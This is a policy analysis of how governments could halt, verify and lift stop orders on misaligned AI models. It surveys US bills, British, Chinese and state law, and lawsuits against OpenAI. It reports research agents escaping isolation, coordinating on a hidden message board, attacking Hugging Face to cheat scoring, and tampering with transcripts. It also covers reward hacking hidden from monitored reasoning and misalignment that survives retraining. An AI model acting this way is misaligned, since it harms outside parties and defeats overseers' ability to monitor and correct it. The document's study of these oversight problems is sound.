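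Early court review would be a better check. A judge could decide within a few days whether a provisional order had any reasonable factual basis. The order could stay in force during the review, so the review would add little danger. The main drawback is that officials would have to defend a technical judgment in court while they were still investigating.

The Secretary might instead do nothing, since the bill allows action but never requires it, even after a verification organization reports an imminent catastrophe. An official who depended on a developer's political support, or feared blame for a costly shutdown, could ignore the report. A duty to answer each report in writing within a few days would make reports harder to ignore.

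### Acting too soon

Critics of the bills could object that Congress is moving too fast. Obernolte and Trahan added section 8 within seven weeks, during a summer of alarming incidents. Nobody has good evidence that $1 billion or 50 casualties is the right threshold. Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold but couldn't lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

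Lieu answers that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The hurried June order supports this, because even a flawed law would have given both sides a hearing and a list of conditions for lifting the order.

Both arguments have some force, and an expiry date for the power would partly address both. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's orders would expire but the authority to issue them would not. If that authority lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, lawmakers would have to review how officials had used it and whether the thresholds made sense. But Congress might let a useful power lapse through inaction.

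### Where the bills stand

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

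Supporters of the two July bills had wanted to move much faster. Lieu said on August 6 that the Kill Switch Act had to pass this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and hoped to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Opponents blocked Warner's bill on the Senate floor on September 29. Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act in November, so a later version may differ from the July text.

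Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, including the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, S. 2938. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and can choose which bills get hearings and votes, which should help Trahan's and Lieu's proposals. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the proposals will still need Republican support, as well as President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The president might welcome a clear legal power for the Commerce Department, but the FRONTIER Act would also stop the White House from restricting models over catastrophic risk in any other way.

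## Powers in Britain, China and the American states

Chinese law already allows the government to keep a model from the public before it has hurt anyone, a power that Congress is still debating. But Chinese officials mainly test for forbidden content, and a misaligned model could easily pass. Britain has no such law. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have passed bills that require large developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Several state attorneys general are now asking judges for orders that go much further.

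### Who could delay a release in Britain

UK AISI can't delay a release, because it is a team inside a government department and has no statutory powers. It can only report its findings to the developer and ministers, or publish them.

Ministers have no AI law to use either, so they would have to rely on a general one. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, ask a court to order internet providers to block a service, but the act is about illegal content and content that harms children. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers stop deals that give a buyer control of a company or a valuable asset. They might use it to block a sale of the example model's weights, but a customer who pays for answers gains no control over the model. British powers to recall unsafe consumer goods mostly cover physical products.

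Britain's broadest power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations with the force of an act of Parliament. They could probably use it to order a company to switch off a model. But they can act only if an emergency threatening serious damage has occurred or is about to occur, the need is urgent, and existing law is inadequate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model spreading through hospital computers might justify using it, but 20 failures in 1,000 test scenarios almost certainly would not.

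The governing Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an independent body. The government then postponed the bill. In November 2026 the Commons business committee still listed the lack of a legal right of access as a gap.

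### Whether to give the institute legal powers

The dispute of September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to hold models back from UK AISI, is probably the best argument for a legal right of access. Anthropic had to weigh a request from its own government against a voluntary arrangement. A British statute would have made access a legal duty, with penalties for refusal, while the White House request had no legal force. A statute would help less if the US government turned its request into an export-control order, because no American company would risk prison to satisfy a British regulator, and it would more likely skip the British market.

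Legal powers might also make developers less cooperative with the institute. Developers now lend it engineers, give it model versions without safeguards and investigate failures with it, as Anthropic did after the Mythos 5 incident. If a bad result could lead to a ban, a developer's lawyers would want to approve every conversation with the institute.

Britain uses two bodies to deal with a similar problem in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority can ground aircraft. Parliament could likewise give UK AISI a right of access to models and give a regulator or minister the power to stop a dangerous one. This seems better than giving the institute both powers. However, developers would still know that its findings were going to the body that could stop their models, and that body would need enough expertise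 to understand them.

Another objection is that Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, so a developer facing strict rules there could launch late, as several have done with AI products in the European Union. Ministers seeking AI investment have reason to worry about that. But if a safety review delayed the example model's British launch by a few months, the delay would achieve part of the review's purpose. It would not affect the model's use inside an American company, and no British order could easily do so.

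If the developer of the example model gave British officials access, they might reproduce the 20 failures within a few days and ask for a postponement. If the developer refused to postpone, ministers could publish the results, keep the model out of government departments and warn hospitals and power companies about it, but these measures would not stop the release.

### How China registers an AI service

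China regulates generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, through interim measures that took effect in August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment and register before offering the public any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot. The process has five main steps:

1. The company assesses its service against a national standard, either itself or through an outside tester.
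2. It applies to the internet regulator's office in its province. The application includes the assessment, information about the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the application and tries out the service. If it finds problems, the company has to fix them and submit again.
4. The office forwards the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which does its own review.
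5. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and issues a registration number, which the company must display.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model goes through a shorter local process.

The standard, whose current version took effect in November 2025, lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state or undermine national unity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as the right to privacy. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability, which matter mostly for specialized services such as medical advice.

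Assessors test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer. The standard allows it to refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, some about politics and history, so that developers can't pass by making a model refuse everything.

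The measures set no deadline for officials to decide. Chinese lawyers commonly estimate that a decision takes three to six months, so a company that applied 30 days before its planned release would probably miss that date.

China calls its registration process a filing, but it works much like a license because the developer has to satisfy officials before launch. Officials rarely need to refuse an application formally, because they can keep asking for changes while the service stays unregistered. A company could in principle challenge a decision before a higher authority or a court, but it would be challenging the regulator whose approval it needs for its next product.

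Once a service is running, officials can issue a warning and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked, and app stores remove apps that lack the required documents. In August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. Officials don't need a judge's permission for any of this, which makes the Chinese system fast but easy to abuse.

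### Whether content control could catch misalignment

If a Chinese company had developed the example model, the model would probably pass China's tests. Assessors would ask it questions and grade each answer, but its failures happened during longer tasks in which it had an opportunity to deceive or sabotage. Correct answers about Chinese history, for example, do not show whether a model will tamper with the checks on its code.

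The CAC's 90% pass mark is also too low for this purpose. It allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable when the worst result is an embarrassing sentence. The example model failed 20 of 1,000 misalignment scenarios, so it would pass even if the CAC adopted those scenarios and kept its threshold.

Chinese authorities know about the danger. The 2024 version of the standard directed developers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but set no test for them. A national safety framework published in September 2025 also discusses loss of human control, but it is non-binding guidance.

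The gaps in coverage may be harder to fix than the test. The interim measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not affect the example model's internal use. They also regulate services, and a developer that posts a model's weights online for anyone to download is arguably not offering one. Companies that then run the model for the Chinese public would still have to register. This second gap is large because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

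Still, China has a process for reviewing AI services before launch, which Britain lacks. Officials can demand explanations of a service's training data and algorithms, and can keep it off the market without proving that it is dangerous. If they learned about the 20 failures, they could hold up the registration indefinitely. They could also summon the company's managers for a talk, and few Chinese companies would ignore the summons, even where the measures don't apply. Officials would need new expertise to add a misalignment test to this process, but perhaps not a new law.

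China may still pass a new AI law. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Read literally, "life cycle" includes training and internal use, which the interim measures leave out. But the government put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and no such law followed. Until officials publish a draft, it is unclear whether the standards will cover misalignment or mostly extend content control to earlier stages.

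### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closely resembles New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares all three with the June draft of the federal bill, which borrowed much of their structure. The three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

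| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Regular filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
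| Power to block a release | No | No | No |

California's SB 53 would require the developer of the example model to publish a report by the day of release, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The report would have to mention the 20 failures only if the developer thought they were relevant to such a risk. The developer wouldn't have to report them earlier as an incident, because SB 53, like the FRONTIER Act, doesn't count deception in tests designed to elicit it. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. An official might read about the failures in one of these summaries but couldn't order the developer to do anything about them.

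SB 53 gives the state one indirect way to object to a release, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a developer had promised in its framework not to release a model that deceives its overseers, releasing the example model would be a violation. The penalty of up to $1 million would be a weak deterrent, since a halt would cost about that much every half hour at the $50 million a day calculated earlier. The rule also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

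New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties modeled on California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

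Under the ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, without needing official approval, and a judge might have disagreed later. Critics could fairly complain that nobody knew what made a risk "unreasonable". As under the FRONTIER Act, officials would also have struggled to connect the example model's failures to harm on that scale. But a court could have considered the question before anyone was hurt, while the amended act gives courts no clear opportunity to do so. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that contained a similar ban.

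### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Courts can act without a special AI law. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company also says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face days after it happened.

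Bonta relies on two old and very general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law deals with conduct that threatens the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as polluting a river. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta wants the following:

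- an injunction;
- abatement, meaning that OpenAI would have to end the nuisance;
- disgorgement, the surrender of money it gained from the conduct;
- civil penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation.

The penalties depend on what a judge counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if each of the 80 losses of control counts as a violation, or $44 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face does. Even $44 million would be small for OpenAI, so the injunction matters more.

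OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that Bonta was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had found, as Barmann reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). His reply doesn't answer the claim about poor monitoring, but it points to a weakness of lawsuits, since an injunction against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to test their models in the same way.

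### Whether an injunction could restrict a model

*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. A judge might order the company to isolate its test systems and monitor its agents continuously, and might also forbid it to run a particular model until it had done so, which would amount to a stop order. Such an order could cover testing and internal use, because Bonta's complaint concerns both.

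California's Unfair Competition Law allows orders against a company that "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, so a judge can act before any harm occurs. The state's supreme court also held in 1983 that when a government will probably win under a law that authorizes injunctions, judges should presume that the public interest outweighs the harm to the defendant. A developer losing millions of dollars a day would certainly try to rebut this presumption, which requires showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

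Other plaintiffs are asking for more. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to block OpenAI from developing new models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking, among other things, an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). On November 12, four nonprofits sued five groups of companies in San Francisco. They want to stop the development or deployment of more capable systems altogether, and to stop AI systems from independently researching such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

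The broadest requests seem the least likely to succeed. An injunction has to be clear enough for the company to know whether it is complying, but no accepted test shows that a model is aligned with human values. Since nobody can currently ensure alignment, the order the eight states want might amount to an outright ban on self-improving models. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, which the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs but not of Bonta.

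State governments also lack testers. In a letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) argued that national bodies such as CAISI can do testing that "a state simply cannot do", especially testing that requires sensitive information or national security expertise. The company had an interest in saying so, but it was largely right about capacity. The California Attorney General's Office can demand documents, and it announced such a demand on September 30 in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. When he sued 47 days after the announcement, he still did not have a full list of the incidents.

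Courts can move quickly when a request is narrow. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), dated April 10, a woman using the name Jane Doe asked a San Francisco judge to make OpenAI cut off one ChatGPT user and to hold a hearing three days later. Complicated cases take far longer. Florida's request, filed on September 28, was still pending 46 days later. In California's best-known public nuisance case, several local governments fought the makers of lead paint from 2000 until a settlement in 2019.

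Bonta has one more source of influence, though only over OpenAI, which signed a binding agreement with his office when it restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee can halt a release. Bonta could insist on a proper review, but the company would still make the decision.

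For the example model, Bonta's case would depend on what the developer did after it found the 20 failures. If the developer published them, kept the model away from the open internet and monitored it closely, a judge would find little unfair in its conduct. If the developer advertised the model as reliable, or let it run unsupervised on machines connected to the internet, the test results would show that the company knew about the danger. Bonta might then get a temporary order restricting how the company used the model. An order delaying the release would be harder to get, because Bonta would have 30 days and no testers of his own to persuade a judge that the model threatened the public, even though it had harmed nobody.

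## Making a stop order hold and deciding when to lift it

A stop order works only if it covers every way the model can run. If an order forbade only the release of the example model, its developer could still use it internally, share it with partners and train a successor from it. Officials would also have to check that the developer was obeying the order and eventually decide whether to lift it.

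### What an order has to cover

Public access is the easiest kind of access to end and to check. The developer switches the model off on its own servers, and an official with an ordinary account can see whether it still answers. A dishonest developer could offer the same model under another name. To detect this, officials could record the model's answers to a few hundred unusual questions before the shutdown and compare them with answers from the developer's other models. A close match would justify asking for records, though it wouldn't prove a violation.

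Business customers often use a model through a cloud company that hosts it, so the order should bind those companies too. Officials can then compare what the developer reports with the cloud companies' usage and billing records.

Some partners get a model earlier than everyone else, or with fewer restrictions. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google gave its new model first to a select group of cybersecurity defenders. OpenAI planned to limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If partners connect to the developer's servers, the developer can disconnect them. If a partner has its own copy, as the US military does with some Anthropic models, the stop order has to reach the partner directly.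 Officials can get a list of partners and make each one confirm in writing that it has deleted its copy, but they can't prove that no second copy exists.

Internal use is much harder to check. In August 2026 Anthropic said its staff were using an unreleased model, "Model 2", heavily for coding, longer computer tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release it, so a ban on release would not have stopped this use. Officials can't tell from outside which model a developer is running, because its computers look equally busy with any of them. They would need the right to inspect the company and its records of which weights each machine loaded. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can show that two sets of weights are identical. But even slight retraining changes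 the fingerprint, so a different fingerprint doesn't show that the model is really new.

The order must also cover later models built from the suspended one. A developer can continue training the suspended model's weights or train another model on its answers, and either way the new model might have the same fault. To detect this, officials would need records of which weights each training run started from and where its data came from. They probably couldn't trace every item in a large dataset, so they would have to rely partly on penalties for false records and on employees willing to report violations.

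### Weights that nobody can recall

A stop order can't undo the publication or theft of a model's weights, which are a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the developer, who has no way to switch it off.

Hugging Face relied on this independence when it investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish the company's investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines. This also kept stolen passwords in its logs from leaving the company. Neither the model's developer nor the Chinese government could have stopped Hugging Face from running the model.

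A government can still make published weights less convenient to use by ordering websites to remove the file and forbidding cloud companies to offer the model. The cloud ban would affect people who can't afford the hardware to run the model themselves. But these measures wouldn't remove the copies people already have, particularly those abroad. A stop order therefore has to take effect before publication, and it should require the developer to protect the weights from theft for as long as the order lasts.

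### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company ran many agents, which are running copies of a model that carry out tasks, and in many cases meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software. In early July their activity overloaded the service. OpenAI's security team closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The company then resumed its tests of hacking skill, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

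METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new board over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring didn't include the check they were trying to fool, so the attack could not have improved their results.

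The agents gained administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's systems and took passwords and some private data. They later broke into part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

The known damage was limited, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. But this was a serious attack on an outside company, and it was mostly carried out by a model that nobody planned to release, so delaying the model's release would not have helped. An order that restricted internal use but exempted testing would also have failed, because the agents carried out the attack during a test. An order that lets testing continue should require isolated machines and constant monitoring.

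Internal use can be riskier than public use. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that protect its customers. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack computer systems during the same test by a factor of more than 100.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some people at the companies were debating whether to keep future models internal, and others whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The employees' accounts are anonymous and hard to check, but the Hugging Face attack strongly supports Anthropic's reply. A government that blocked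 only the release might even increase internal use, since a developer that couldn't sell its best model would have more reason to use it for research.

### What inspectors could verify

METR's investigation shows what outsiders can learn inside a developer. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. Later they received a broader set of 1,196, and they estimate they eventually saw slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves.

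The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, some recorded commands differed from those an agent had run. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it couldn't rule out subtler changes. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

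An inspector enforcing a stop order would need to know whether a particular model is still running, and might have to rely on the developer's logs to find out. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch proposes outside auditors for all internal use and mandatory logging for untested models. Both would help, as long as the developer stores the logs where its models can't change them.

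The order should also preserve the model for study. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't question the model or reproduce its behavior. Officials could instead require the developer to secure the weights, block ordinary use, and let approved testers run the model on isolated machines.

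### Conditions for lifting an order

Officials should put the conditions for lifting an order in writing as early as they can. The private letters that settled the Fable 5 case left other developers without a standard to follow. The conditions should specify what behavior prompted the order, who will test the repaired model, and what result the model must achieve. Officials should not require a developer to show that the model is safe, because no test can show that.

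OpenAI's restart in early July is an example of lifting a restriction too soon. The security team treated the overload as a security incident, removed exposed login credentials and rebuilt the service. In late May, another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the service without changing the models' behavior, and the agents got around the fix within days. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Under a government order, the developer should have to give whoever decides on a restart every earlier report of the behavior.

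The developer then proposes a fix, which might change the model itself or only the system around it. Changes to the system, such as new instructions, fewer permissions and better monitoring, can work quickly, as the hundredfold reduction at OpenAI suggests. But they leave the fault in the model's weights, so they protect people only where the developer applies them. If officials accept such a fix, the order should still forbid using the model without it.

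Someone other than the developer should do the retesting, using scenarios the developer hasn't seen and so can't have trained the model to pass.

A staged return limits the damage if the retest has missed something. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI carried out a version of this in August. After the attack, the company paused work in which its most capable models could run code or use online tools on its research computers. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case which projects could resume. It gave safety research priority in moving to the new, more secure systems. For two weeks it also paused one kind of training on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Nobody outside the company had to approve any of these steps.

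Monitoring continues after the model returns. OpenAI's new system examines a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to other AI systems, which review its actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models. It says the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this attack when it improved the monitoring, and the next one may look different.

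### When retraining hides the fault

It is harder to confirm that an AI model has been fixed than a car's brake, because a car maker can replace the faulty part and inspect the new one. An AI developer usually trains the model until it stops misbehaving in tests. This may remove the fault, or it may teach the model to misbehave only in situations the tests don't cover.

Google has documented something similar in a small training run, not part of any product, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the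 training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same. Anyone who judged the first run by the model's reasoning would have thought cheating was declining.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining could repair a misaligned model in *Conditional misalignment*. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. But when the researchers told it to format each answer like code, which resembled its earlier insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers under the same instruction.

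The repair had therefore worked fairly well, but less completely than the standard test suggested. The gap was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversation in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test and 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction.

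These were small, artificial experiments, and they don't show that a model hid anything on purpose. The model may have learned that bad behavior belongs only in one setting. The problem for a tester is the same either way, because the model passes the test and still has the fault.

### Evidence beyond a repeated test

The most direct check is to test the model with reminders of the training or situations in which it first went wrong. If the right reminder makes the model fail 0.41% of the time, testers would need about 730 independent runs with it to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But they have to guess the reminder, and they can guess much better with access to the training data.

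Testers can also look inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns of internal activity that contribute to misaligned behavior. When the researchers took a model trained on insecure code and retrained it on correct health information, one of these patterns weakened but did not return to its original level. A pattern that remains elevated is a good reason to keep looking, but a normal reading is weaker evidence that the model is fully repaired, since another pattern might produce the same behavior.

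A third check is to train a copy of the repaired model further on unrelated material and see whether the fault returns. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) makes this one of its three criteria for judging a repair, along with how well the repair works at first and whether the model keeps its general abilities. If a little ordinary training brings the deception back, the repair had probably only covered it up. The check is also useful in practice because developers often continue training their models after release.

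Testers should also measure how well their own methods work. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with planted hidden behaviors that they can practice on. If a team finds only half of these behaviors, its failure to find a fault in the example model is weak evidence that there is none.

The best evidence for lifting a stop order would probably be an explanation of how the fault arose. METR has called for independent investigations of how motives for misbehavior emerge in training, according to The Decoder. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized messages had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the research model. A developer that finds such a source can return to a version saved before the bad training and repeat the later steps without it. This costs more than a patch, but it prevents the model from learning the behavior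 instead of suppressing it afterward. The explanation could still be wrong, so the new model would also need testing.

### One cycle for the example model

Suppose officials issue a 45-day provisional order against the example model, the longest the FRONTIER Act allows. They forbid the developer to release the model, share its weights or train other models from it. Only staff investigating the 20 failures may run it, and only on isolated machines. Before officials lift the order, the developer must explain the failures, and the repaired model must get through new CAISI scenarios without deceiving its overseers or sabotaging its task. The results below are invented.

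By day 20, the developer has found that 16 of the 20 failures occurred in the 200 scenarios where the task was impossible. The model failed in 8% of those and in 0.5% of the other 800. The developer traces this to training exercises that rewarded the model for appearing to finish impossible tasks. It trains the model to report such tasks instead and delivers the new version on day 27. CAISI then spends two weeks testing both versions.

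| Test | Failures before the fix | Failures after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 scenarios | 20 | 0 |
| 600 new impossible tasks | 48 | 0 |
| 600 new impossible tasks resembling the faulty exercises | 54 | 9 |

The model would have passed if CAISI had only repeated the original test or had stopped after the first set of new tasks. The last set shows that retraining removed five-sixths of the failures in tasks like the faulty exercises but left a failure rate of 1.5% (95% interval about 0.8% to 2.8%).

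The developer could argue that a 1.5% failure rate in an unusual kind of task is tolerable with good monitoring. That might justify letting a few engineers use the model for low-risk work, but it is a weaker argument for a public release. Testers found this reminder only after the developer had identified the faulty exercises, and there may be other reminders that nobody has thought of.

On day 44, officials therefore replace the provisional order with a final one. They ask the developer to go back to a version saved before the faulty exercises and repeat the later training without them. If the rebuilt model passes all three tests, officials can allow monitored internal use first, then access for a few partners, and finally a public release. The early stages would provide a record of how the model behaves during real work, which further tests could not.

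## Whether governments have the staff and speed to do this

In the hypothetical repair of the example model, CAISI spends two weeks testing two versions of one model. A real testing body would have to do this for several developers at once, and any of them might bring out another model before the first review ended. UK AISI could probably keep up with a few developers. CAISI, which would do the testing under several American proposals, has much less money than UK AISI and lost two directors in 2026.

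### Money, people and computing power

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, spreads the loan over two years and estimates the center's working budget at about $15 million.

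UK AISI reports an annual budget of £66 million, or about $89 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this at almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. Both are roughly right, depending on whether one counts a loan as part of CAISI's funding. The gap is likely to widen, because in October the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, nearly two years of its present budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

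In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put UK AISI's staff at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute now lists more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI, which implies CAISI has perhaps 30. UK AISI also has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, though it shares them with other researchers.

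The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. To buy some of the expertise it lacks, the Commission advertised contracts in 2025 worth about €9 million for help with testing, including one on loss of control.

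CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if it did most of them after signing its first agreements with developers. UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. The AI Office has announced no evaluations under the Act. These counts are hard to compare because an evaluation can be a quick run of standard questions or weeks of work on one model.

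IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic testing and $84 million to do everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to it. The president's request for fiscal 2027 is $27 million, close to the lower figure. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show a $17 million increase for AI, most of it apparently for CAISI.

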